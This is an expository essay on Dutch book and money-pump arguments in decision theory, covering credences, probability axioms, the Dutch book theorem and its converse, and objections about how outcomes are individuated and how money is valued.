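# Dutch books, money pumps and what agents care about: whether arguments for coherence are circular

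## Beliefs, preferences and outcomes: the ideas the arguments use

Dutch book arguments and money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. A Dutch book argument concerns a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. It describes a set of bets that the person would accept individually, given those beliefs, but that together lose money whatever happens. A money-pump argument concerns a person whose preferences run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It describes a series of trades after which the person has paid for something they could have kept for free. Defenders of these arguments conclude that such inconsistent beliefs and preferences are irrational.

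Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, and preferences are coherent if they obey a short list of axioms of their own. This is a modest standard, since a coherent person can still be badly wrong about the facts, or cruel. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) hoped to give formal conditions for rational choice, just as logic gives formal conditions for rational belief without telling anyone what to believe.

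### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is likely but far from certain might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain before evening.

Bets connect these numbers with behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* takes the standard form of a bet from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In this form, a bet on a proposition has a stake, S, and a price, qS. The buyer pays the price and collects the stake only if the proposition is true, so the net result is S − qS if it is true and −qS if it is false. The betting quotient, q, is the price as a share of the stake.

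A bet on rain with a stake of $10 and a price of $7 leaves the buyer $3 ahead if it rains and $7 behind if it stays dry. For a person whose credence in rain is 0.7, the expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7, which is zero, so $7 looks like a fair price whether they are buying or selling the bet. Dutch book arguments rely on a link like this between how strongly a person believes a proposition and the price they consider fair for a bet on it.

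Three axioms of probability tell a person how credences in different propositions must fit together:

- **Non-negativity:** no credence is lower than 0.
- **Normalisation:** a proposition that is true as a matter of logic, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1.
- **Finite additivity:** if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two separate credences.

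Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that Ann will win a race and 0.3 that Ben will, and knows that they cannot tie. Additivity then requires a credence of 0.5 that one of the two will win. A credence of 0.6 would break the axiom, even if each of the three numbers looked sensible by itself. Some writers apply the second axiom only to the truths of elementary logic, while others apply it to every necessary truth, including "nothing is both red and green all over".

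The argument that links these axioms to betting goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, dates Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" to 1926, when he presented it to the Moral Science Club in Cambridge. It was published in 1931, after his death. Ramsey remarked only in passing that a bookmaker could "make book" against anyone who broke the laws of probability, that is, buy and sell bets so as to profit whatever happens. Because the remark is short, philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. De Finetti reached the same idea independently. He lectured on it in Paris in 1935 and published the lectures as *La prévision* (1937).

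De Finetti identified a person's credences with their betting quotients, and called credences "coherent" when no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. By a theorem, quotients that violate the probability axioms always allow such a set of bets. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes a common reading on which he meant the identification as a definition, so that having a credence just is being disposed to bet in a certain way. Other writers treat the betting price as evidence of a belief that exists apart from it. Both Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the loss as a way of revealing it.

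### States, acts and outcomes

Betting is one case of a more general pattern, which most decision theorists describe in terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published in 1954) uses "the world" to mean whatever the person is uncertain about. A state is a full description of the world, at least in the respects that matter. An act is anything the person might choose to do, and each act leads to some consequence in each state. Later writers usually say "outcome" instead of "consequence".

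His own example is a cook making an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
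| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are the states and the cells are the outcomes. The cook has credences about the states and preferences about the outcomes. The cook would rather not have a saucer to wash, but wasting five eggs would be worse. If the cook also doubts whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, Savage doubles the number of states, so that each one specifies both whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the others.

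It is easy to put an item in the wrong list. *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory* (Machina 2003) sets three conditions on a proper list of states: no two states can hold together, at least one must hold, and the agent's choice must not affect how likely they are. The second condition is hard to guarantee in practice. For instance, the sixth egg might be hollow, and then neither column of the table fits.

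Machina illustrates the third condition with a homeowner deciding whether to buy a lightning rod. The states are a big lightning strike, a small one and none at all. Either strike would burn down the house without a rod, but only a big strike would burn it down with one. Whether the house burns down is part of the outcome, not the state, because the rod changes the chance of a fire. The outcome also includes any money the homeowner spent on the rod.

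### Prospects, preferences and utility

Credences about states turn an act into a prospect, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. In an example in *Decision problems*, a traveller can take the bus, which means paying for a ticket and arriving late if traffic is heavy or early if it is light. If the traveller's credence in heavy traffic is 0.3, taking the bus is a prospect with a 0.3 chance of "ticket paid, late" and a 0.7 chance of "ticket paid, early". If walking always takes the same time, it is a sure prospect, which has only one possible outcome.

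A preference is a comparison between two such options. Savage's rough test is that a person prefers one act to another if they would choose it when only those two were available. The test is rough because someone with no preference still has to pick one. Davidson and colleagues add that a preference is better thought of as a lasting disposition, and that single choices are evidence of it. Otherwise, any apparent conflict between two choices could be explained as a change of mind.

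Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, puts the division of labour simply: utilities represent what an agent values, and credences represent how she sees the world. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ u(o) · p(o), summed over every outcome o of the prospect X.

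Suppose the traveller assigns a utility of 10 to arriving early by bus, 2 to arriving late by bus, and 7 to walking. The expected utility of the bus is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the traveller should take the bus. If the credence in heavy traffic rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the bus's expected utility falls to 6 and the traveller should walk, even though the outcomes and their utilities are unchanged.

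Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent's preferences always follow this pattern for some assignment of utilities. It would be a strange thing to demand outright, since few people carry such numbers in their heads. Its defenders derive it from conditions on preference that mention no utilities at all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works with four axioms, which together entail the theory for prospects with a finite number of possible outcomes:

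- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

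Transitivity rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Independence requires that someone who prefers Paris to Rome also prefer a coin toss between Paris and staying at home to a coin toss between Rome and staying at home, because the tosses differ only in the city. Continuity requires that someone who prefers Paris to Rome, and Rome to a week in hospital, accept a small enough risk of the hospital for a chance to go to Paris rather than take a certain trip to Rome. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money-pump arguments, but his argument for continuity only comes close to being one.

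The first money pump appeared in the 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. Their Mr. S. can choose among three academic posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank whenever the difference in salary is small, so he prefers the full professorship to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant one. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige. His preferences form a circle, and a department head charges him each time he switches to a post he prefers. The psychologist Ward Edwards and two colleagues introduced the name "money pump" ten years later.

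### What counts as an outcome

Mr. S. cares about rank and salary, and the story works because it describes his options only by rank and salary. The usual definition of an outcome is meant to ensure this match between what an agent cares about and how the options are described. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. He credits the definition to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1965 lecture on the subject came out in revised form as *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (1966). Savage's definition is just as broad. He called consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", and his examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God.

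The definition's reference to the agent matters because the same event can be described in more or less detail. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives the example of a discussion with a friend, Barbara, that is turning into a quarrel. You can stay, slam the door on your way out, or leave calmly, and if you stay she may start shouting. Suppose you leave calmly. Game theorists usually identify the outcome with the actions people actually took, so they would count only one outcome here, that you left calmly. But if you also care about what Barbara would have done, leaving calmly when she would have shouted if you had stayed is a different outcome from leaving calmly when she wouldn't have, even though the actions are the same.

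Davidson and colleagues already relied on this freedom in 1955. They considered the objection that tastes change, so a person might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z today but z to x tomorrow. They replied that x today and x tomorrow are different alternatives, which makes four alternatives instead of three and removes the circle. The reply is plausible for changing tastes, but without limits, this kind of redescription can remove other inconsistencies too.

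Every Dutch book or money-pump argument therefore needs a list of the states that could obtain and a list of the outcomes that matter. The claim that certain bets bring a loss in every state depends on the first list for what counts as "every state" and on the second for what counts as a "loss". The simplest money pumps involve no uncertainty, so they have only one state and depend almost entirely on the list of outcomes. The claim that Mr. S. is back where he started, only poorer, assumes that the professorship he holds at the end is the same as the one he began with, and that having less money is worse for him. Gustafsson openly accepts that freely losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it.

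Adding detail to the list of states also has a different effect from adding detail to the list of outcomes. Savage held that a more detailed list of states does no harm in principle. If the world is one brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state. If the world is the whole dozen, the same words cover 2,048 states, one for each possible condition of the other eleven eggs, but the person's attitude to the brown egg can stay the same. A more detailed list of outcomes gives the person new pairs to rank, and so changes what counts as a consistent ranking. An outsider also can't draw up the list of outcomes from the facts alone. Machina makes a similar point about food. Anyone can sort it into fruits, vegetables and grains, but sorting it into delicious, filling and unpleasant requires knowing who will eat it.

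Decision theory has no settled procedure for making the second list. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that the standard theory assumes that the description of a choice already contains everything relevant to the agent, and so gives no way to judge whether the description is a good one. Davidson and colleagues had earlier denied that any particular evaluation follows from formal considerations alone. Yet both arguments conclude that the agent's credences or preferences are irrational and ought to change. If we need an account of what the agent values before we can identify a loss, it is unclear whether an argument from loss can show how the agent should value things.

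## How incoherent credences lead to a certain loss

The Dutch book argument for the probability axioms has four premises:

1. If a person's credence in a proposition is p, then $p is a fair price, for that person, for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false.
2. If a person's fair prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money in every state.
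3. If a person's fair prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices loses money in every state.
4. A person is irrational if their fair prices allow a certain loss that other prices would have ruled out.

It follows that anyone whose credences break the axioms is irrational. Premise 2 is the Dutch book theorem and premise 3 is its converse. Both are mathematical results, so most of the disagreement is about the link between credences and prices and the step from a certain loss to irrationality.

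The argument also needs the converse, that coherent credences do not lead to a certain loss, but many presentations leave it out. Alan Hájek (2008), in a survey chapter also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that everyone who breaks the axioms will eventually die, but that this is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too. Likewise, a certain loss would be no reason to have coherent credences if coherent people also faced one.

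In this argument, a price for a bet is fair if the person is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. The premise that this price matches the person's credence also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to them, which is often false.

### Proof of the theorem

For each axiom, the proof describes a set of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent whose credences violate that axiom. Each bet pays $1 if it wins.

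**Non-negativity.** Suppose a person has a credence of −0.2 in some proposition. Their fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true is then −$0.20, and selling the bet at that price means paying someone 20 cents to take it. The person loses $0.20 if the proposition is false and $1.20 if it is true. In general, someone with a credence of −n loses at least $n.

**Normalisation.** Suppose the person has a credence of 0.9 that it will either rain or not rain. They will sell a bet on this for 90 cents and must pay out $1 whatever the weather, so they lose 10 cents. If their credence is 1.1, they will pay $1.10 for a bet that returns exactly $1, and again they lose 10 cents.

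Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a person has a credence of 0.3 in each but 0.5 in "A or B", when the additivity axiom requires 0.6. They buy bets on A and on B for 30 cents each and sell a bet on "A or B" for 50 cents.

| State | Bet on A (bought) | Bet on B (bought) | Bet on "A or B" (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| B is true | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
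| Neither is true | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

The person loses 10 cents in every state. Together, the bets on A and B pay $1 in exactly the states where the bet on "A or B" pays $1, so the person has in effect bought a bet for 60 cents and sold the same bet for 50 cents.

This works for any credences p in A, q in B and r in "A or B" where r is less than p + q, and the loss is p + q − r. If r is greater than p + q, the person sells the two separate bets and buys the combined one. In the race between Ann and Ben, someone with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would sell the separate bets for a total of 50 cents and buy the combined bet for 60, so they would also lose 10 cents in every state.

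The opponent can work out which bets to offer from the person's prices alone, without inside information. Hájek contrasts this with a bookmaker who already knows who won the race. That bookmaker can take anyone's money, but the same bets would have made the bettor money if the race had gone differently.

The loss is certain only because the table lists no state in which A and B are both true. In such a state, both of the bets the person bought would pay out, and the person would finish 90 cents ahead. The bets therefore reveal a mistake in the person's credences only if the person is already committed to treating A and B as incompatible.

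The table also assumes that placing a bet doesn't change the person's credences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example where this fails. Someone who is confident that they will buy no bets today should not pay close to $1 for a bet on that proposition, since buying the bet would make the proposition false. A related assumption, called the package principle, is that anyone who would accept each bet separately would accept them all together. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour, a bet on her good mood looks worse.

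The remedy in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is to consider only propositions whose probability does not depend on which bets the person makes. If consistency requires the same thing of beliefs on every subject, it is enough to show that the axioms hold for these propositions. Hájek rejects a similar restriction on the package principle because a person's only incoherent credences might concern propositions where the bets interfere with one another, and defenders of the argument want it to cover those credences too. The remedy is reasonable if the axioms, like the laws of logic, apply to every subject, but the bets alone can't show that they do.

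### Proof of the converse

Now take a person whose credences obey the axioms. Suppose they buy a bet on a proposition X with stake S, at the price p(X)S. Weighting the possible gain and loss by the person's credences gives an expected value of

p(X) · (S − p(X)S) + (1 − p(X)) · (−p(X)S) = 0.

Selling the bet reverses the sign of both terms, so its expected value is still zero. Expected values add, so any finite set of bets at this person's prices also has an expected value of zero.

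An expected value is also an average of the totals in the different states, weighted by the person's credences in those states. If every total were negative, the average would be negative too. Since the average is zero, at least one state has a total of zero or more, so the bets cannot lose in every state.

The proof uses all three axioms. Non-negativity and normalisation ensure that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1, so an average of losses must be a loss. Additivity ensures that the credence in X equals the sum of the credences in the states where X is true, so calculating the expected value bet by bet gives the same answer as calculating it state by state.

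The two methods give different results for the incoherent person in the table. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the person's own credences. For the bet on A, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0. But no set of weights on the three states gives credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and the three bets together lose 10 cents in every state. If the person raises their credence in "A or B" to 0.6, they sell that bet for 60 cents instead of 50, and the three bets together break even in every state.

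De Finetti also had a geometrical proof that covers the theorem and its converse together. The explanation in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* treats a person's credences as the coordinates of a point. In the example, that point is (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). Each state is a point as well, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one:

- (1, 0, 1) if A is true
- (0, 1, 1) if B is true
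- (0, 0, 0) if neither is true

The coherent credences are the points on the triangle with these three corners, because each is a weighted average of the corners. The incoherent person's point lies off the triangle, and the nearest point on it is (4/15, 4/15, 8/15). The person's point is higher by 1/30 in each of the first two coordinates and lower by 1/30 in the third. These differences give the Dutch book, in which the person buys a bet on A and a bet on B, and sells a bet on "A or B", all of the same size.

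The distance also measures how incoherent the person is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) defines incoherence as the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked. It shows that this equals the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one credence moves. The bets in the table have total stakes of $3 and lose the person 10 cents, which is 1/30 of a dollar per dollar staked.

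### Which states and how many bets

The converse holds only if the axioms require full credence in every statement that is true in all the listed states. Suppose normalisation requires this only for the truths of elementary logic. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a person could then obey the axioms and still doubt that if one particular thing has a property, something has it. This statement is not provable in elementary logic, but it is true in every possible situation, so a person who sells a bet on it for 90 cents will certainly lose 10 cents.

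Hájek's example of water shows why one response, requiring certainty about every necessary truth, asks too much. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H₂O, so a bet against "water is H₂O" loses in every possible situation. Yet someone who knows no chemistry can reasonably be unsure that water is H₂O. Hájek takes the argument to concern only irrationality that a person could detect by reasoning alone. On that view, the list of states should include every possibility that reasoning alone cannot rule out, even if chemistry can.

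It can be very hard to work out by reasoning alone whether a mathematical statement is a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible for someone who knows it is one or the other but has no idea which. But if the statement is a logical truth, they will sell a $1 bet on it for 50 cents and certainly lose 50 cents. Vineberg notes that they might do better in a betting contest by guessing and posting a price of $0 or $1, even though neither price would reflect their evidence. Hájek replies that the argument sets a standard for an ideal reasoner who knows all the truths of logic. This defends the argument but leaves open how far it applies to people, who often have good reason to be unsure about logic.

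In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse: if a person's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets that she considers fair can guarantee her a loss. With infinitely many bets, a person can have good reason to accept each one and still end up worse off overall. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrated the problem in 2004 with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants to eat as much as she can, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and she must leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, she does better to take any given piece than to leave it, but if she takes them all, she has to leave the Garden.

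This weakens the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, because that argument needs infinitely many bets. Countable additivity extends the additivity axiom to infinite lists of propositions. De Finetti and Savage both declined to treat it as a requirement of rationality. It would forbid a person to be equally confident in each ticket winning a lottery with infinitely many tickets, which seems at least permissible.

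### The objection from certain gains

The person in the table is equally willing to buy or sell at their own prices. If they sell the bets on A and B for 30 cents each and buy the bet on "A or B" for 50 cents, they gain 10 cents in every state. Incoherent credences always allow a certain gain as well as a certain loss. Coherent credences allow neither, since a set of bets with an expected value of zero can't win in every state or lose in every state. Hájek objected in 2005 that if the possibility of a certain loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a certain gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent. Vineberg calls this reasoning the "Czech Book Argument".

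Hájek repairs the argument by having the person accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A sensible person with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads would buy a $1 bet on heads for 50 cents, but would be even happier to buy it for 40. The premise about prices should therefore be that the person will buy a bet at their fair price or less, and sell it at their fair price or more.

With this change, coherent people can make certain gains too. If someone offers a bet on heads for 40 cents and a bet on tails for 40 cents, a coherent person can buy both, spend 80 cents and collect $1 however the coin lands. But coherent people still can't suffer a certain loss, because every bet they accept has an expected value of zero or more. The same is true of any finite set of those bets, so by the reasoning in the converse proof the set can't lose in every state. Incoherent people can still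 suffer a certain loss, because they accept all the bets in the original Dutch books. Of these two possibilities, only a certain loss now distinguishes incoherent people from coherent ones.

The repair answers the objection, but it doesn't show that incoherent people will lose money in practice. They would lose in a game Hájek describes, where one player has to publish prices and the other then chooses the size and direction of every bet. An opponent who wants to win will always choose the direction that makes an incoherent player lose. Outside a game like this, people can refuse to bet, and few meet such an opponent. Hájek compares the danger to a trip to Venice. Only people who go there can die a painful death in Venice, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. Many defenders therefore treat the loss as a sign of a flaw in the person's evaluations, not as the flaw itself.

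### Bets placed at different times

People can also be vulnerable to a Dutch book because of how they plan to change their credences. Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns only E should adopt the credence in A that they previously had on the supposition that E is true. David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against people who plan to follow a different rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

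For example, suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that tonight's forecast will predict rain. On the supposition that it does, their credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8, but they plan to move only to 0.6 if they hear such a forecast. A bookmaker can offer them these bets:

- **Now:** for 80 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, with a refund if the forecast does not predict rain.
- **Now:** for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if the forecast predicts rain.
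- **Tonight, if the forecast predicts rain:** the bookmaker buys back the bet on rain for 60 cents.

If the forecast does not predict rain, the person gets a refund on the larger bet and loses the 10 cents they paid for the smaller one. If it does predict rain, they lose 20 cents by selling the larger bet back and gain 10 cents on the smaller one. They lose 10 cents either way, though every price was fair when they accepted it. As Vineberg explains, the bookmaker can count on this loss only because the person has already settled on a plan. The argument therefore counts against planning to follow a different rule, not against every unplanned change of mind.

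Adding up these gains and losses also assumes that money is worth the same to the person before and after the forecast. If a forecast of rain means they will need cash for a taxi, 60 cents tonight might be worth more to them than the 80 cents they paid earlier. Hájek makes the more general point that a person has to evaluate the later bet in a changed world, and may reasonably revise their prices when they know it has changed.

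A similar Dutch book seems to support a much more doubtful principle. Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984, requires a person's credence today to equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, discusses people who will feel sure after ten drinks that they can drive safely, and who should not trust that future confidence now. If the argument for Reflection fails, Lewis's argument might fail too. This is the central problem in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, distinguishes the two arguments. To choose the right bet against someone who violates Reflection, the bookmaker must know that person's later credence infallibly, but the book against rival updating rules does not require this.

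*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) describes a case with a fair coin. If it lands heads, a person will be certain of heads tomorrow. If it lands tails, their credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Their credence today is 0.5, but their expected credence tomorrow is 0.75, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker buys a bet from them today for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If their credence is still 0.5 tomorrow, the bookmaker sells them two such bets for 50 cents each. They lose 50 cents whichever way the coin lands.

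Whether this shows incoherence depends on why the person fails to work out that a credence of 0.5 tomorrow means tails. If they will know their own credence but will have started to take seriously a possibility they rule out today, that the coin lands heads without their finding out, Zollman and Dorst show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit under all three sets of betting rules they consider. If the person will not know their own credence, a bookmaker who has to fix every offer in advance cannot guarantee a profit. A bookmaker who can respond to the person's prices or choices might be able to, but the person can also learn from those prices and choices, and will then stop violating Reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that people can keep violating Reflection without being open to a Dutch book only if their actions are an unreliable guide to their credences.

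## What a betting loss assumes about value

Whether a Dutch book is bad for a person depends on what they care about. Whether a credence of 0.3 makes 30 cents a fair price for a $1 bet also depends on what they care about, because what someone will pay depends on how they value the money as well as how likely they think they are to win. The standard argument covers only people who value money and bets in a particular way, and most people don't value them that way.

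### Wanting money, and wanting every dollar equally

The most basic assumption is that the person wants money. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018) points out that a person can have reasonable beliefs without caring about money. A monk who has given up property can have a credence of 0.3 in rain without having a price at which he would bet on it. If he accepts a Dutch book, he loses nothing he values. Someone who enjoys betting might also knowingly give up 10 cents for an evening's entertainment.

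People who do want money rarely value every dollar equally. In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Maher describes someone who wants to take the bus home. The fare is $1 and they have 60 cents. A bookmaker offers to take the 60 cents, toss a coin and pay them $1 if it lands heads. Since 60 cents won't get them home, this is a good offer, and it would be just as good if the bet were on tails. If betting prices measured credences, this person would have a credence of at least 0.6 in heads and at least 0.6 in tails, even though they know the coin is fair.

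One remedy is to keep the stakes small, assuming that small sums don't change what the next dollar is worth, but the bus fare example shows that they sometimes do. Another is to imagine bets that pay in units of value instead of dollars. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) assumes that a person's utility rises in proportion to some quantity, and notes that any quantity would do as well as money. A loss in units of value is bad for the person by definition, but we need a way to measure value before we can describe the bets.

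### The value of several bets together

The argument also relies on the package principle, that people who would accept each bet separately would accept them all together. Frederic Schick made it the target of his objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). In the version given by Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the argument needs two equalities, where A and B cannot both be true and V is the value of a bet to the person:

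V(bet on A) + V(bet on B) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "A or B").

The second equality is hard to deny, because the payoffs are the same in every state. The first is the package principle, which doesn't follow from consistency alone. Suppose a person would pay 30 cents for a bet on A, 30 cents for a bet on B, and 50 cents for either the pair or the single bet on "A or B". Once they have bought the bet on A, they will pay only 20 cents more for the bet on B, so the bookmaker can't make a profit by selling them the pair and buying back the single bet.

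In Armendt's example, such a person has $2, enough for the $1 bus but not for the $6 cab they would prefer. They are willing to bet $1 to win $6 if a die lands six, since they can still take the bus if they lose. They would make the same bet on a five for the same reason. They won't make both bets, because they would have to walk if the die landed on any other number.

Armendt replies that the dollars in this example don't measure everything at stake, because they leave out the ride home. If the bets paid in units of value, the obvious remaining reason to reject the package principle would be that two losses together are worse than the sum of the two separately. But anyone who thinks this should also think that doubling the stake of a single bet more than doubles the harm of losing it. They should therefore have rejected the earlier assumption that a person's betting quotient stays the same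 whatever the stake. That assumption rests on the idea that how strongly we believe something doesn't depend on the stakes.

This defence is weaker where a package is worth more than its parts. Armendt admits that nothing else in the argument rules this out, and replies only that convincing examples are harder to find. One possible example is a coin of unknown bias. A cautious person might pay only 30 cents for a $1 bet on heads and the same for one on tails, yet value the pair at $1, since together they pay $1 however the coin lands. If a bookmaker offers to buy both bets from this person for 30 cents each, the person can see that the second sale would guarantee a 40-cent loss overall, and refuse it.

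Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, modify the rule against making a sure loss so that it fits non-additive probabilities. The modified rule combines only bets whose payoffs rise and fall together from state to state. A bet on heads and a bet on tails don't do this, since each pays when the other loses, so the rule allows the cautious person's prices. The argument for additivity thus depends on the package principle, which implies that a bet is worth the same whether or not the person holds another bet that offsets its risk.

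### Bets that change what is at stake

Betting on an outcome can also change how much a person wants it. Armendt notes that the argument assumes all the value of a bet lies in its payoffs, and none in whether the proposition itself is true. This assumption fails for a football supporter who is offered a bet against their own team. They may think the team has a 40 per cent chance of winning and still refuse generous odds against it, because they don't want a reason to hope it loses.

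A bet can also interfere with other bets on unrelated subjects. Someone who has staked a large sum on buying no more bets today will refuse every further bet, even one on rain or football. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* therefore confines the argument to bets whose fair prices don't change as the person buys and sells. Hájek rejects restrictions of this kind. One reply is that if a person's credence in "A or B" is too low, many of their credences in related propositions will also break the axioms, and it would be a strange coincidence if bets interfered in all of those cases.

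### Money that is worth more in some states

The argument also assumes that a payoff is worth the same to the person in every state. Suppose someone thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, but a pound is worth twice as much to them if it rains, because they will need a taxi. Let a pound be worth 1 unit in dry weather and 2 units in rain. If they pay £x for a bet that pays £1 in rain, their expected gain is

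0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x.

This is zero when x is 2/3, so their fair price for the bet is about 67p, although their credence in rain is 0.5. The same calculation gives 33p for a bet on dry weather. The two prices add up to £1, so they obey the probability axioms and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book from them. But anyone who treated the prices as credences would conclude that this person thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather.

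In general, the fair price of a £1 bet on a state s is

p(s)v(s) / Σ p(t)v(t), summed over every state t,

where p is the person's credence in a state and v is the value of a pound in it. Different combinations of p and v can give the same price. The price of 67p also fits a person with a credence of 2/3 in rain who values a pound equally in all weather, and a person with a credence of 0.8 for whom a pound is worth half as much when it rains.

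In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used bets in dollars and yen to show that the credence inferred from a person's bets can depend on which currency is assumed to have constant value. In a simplified version of their case, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. A person will pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the rate is 100. If dollars are worth the same to them in both states, a yen is worth twice as much when the rate is 100, so they will pay about 67 yen for a bet that pays 100 yen in that state. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value will infer a credence of 0.5, while one who assumes this of yen will infer 2/3. Both observers are describing the same person's preferences, and no further bet will settle which of them is right.

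If the value of prizes can vary from state to state, even preferences that satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility are compatible with any credences that rule out the same states. To pick out one set of credences, we have to assume that some prize is worth the same in every state.

A natural response is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "a pound when you need a taxi" and "a pound when you don't" are different outcomes and each can have a fixed value. But the first can't occur if it stays dry and the person has no use for a taxi, so a bet can no longer offer the same prize in every state. The fair price of a bet was supposed to depend only on how likely the person is to win a given prize, but now it also depends on which prize they would win.

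### Credence or expected utility?

Suppose now that none of these complications arises, so that money is the only thing a person values and every pound is worth the same to them. There is still a question about what an incoherent person should pay. Pettigrew gives the example of Cináed, who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. According to the usual link between credences and prices, his fair price is £60, so he should sell. But if he weights each result by his credence in it, the expected gain from selling is

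0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

while the expected gain from refusing is zero. Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that a person should choose by this kind of calculation even if their credences are incoherent. Leszek Wroński and Michał Godziszewski renewed the objection in 2017.

On this view, the fair price of a bet on rain is the credence in rain divided by the sum of the credences in rain and no rain. For Cináed, this makes a £100 bet on rain worth £75 and a £100 bet against it worth £25. Although his credences add up to only 0.8, the prices add up to £100, so a bookmaker can't profit from the shortfall. Hedden also gives an example of a person with incoherent credences against whom nobody can construct a Dutch book, provided the person always maximises expected utility.

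Neither rule gives sensible advice in every case. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation should, on the usual rule, pay £98 for a bet that returns £100 if the proposition is true. This risks £98 to gain £2, even though they are equally confident of winning and losing. Expected utility gives a more reasonable limit of £50. But suppose Dima and Esther both have a credence of 0 that it won't rain, while Dima's credence that it will rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under expected utility, both should accept any price up to £100 for a bet that returns £100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to losing. Yet it seems reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99.

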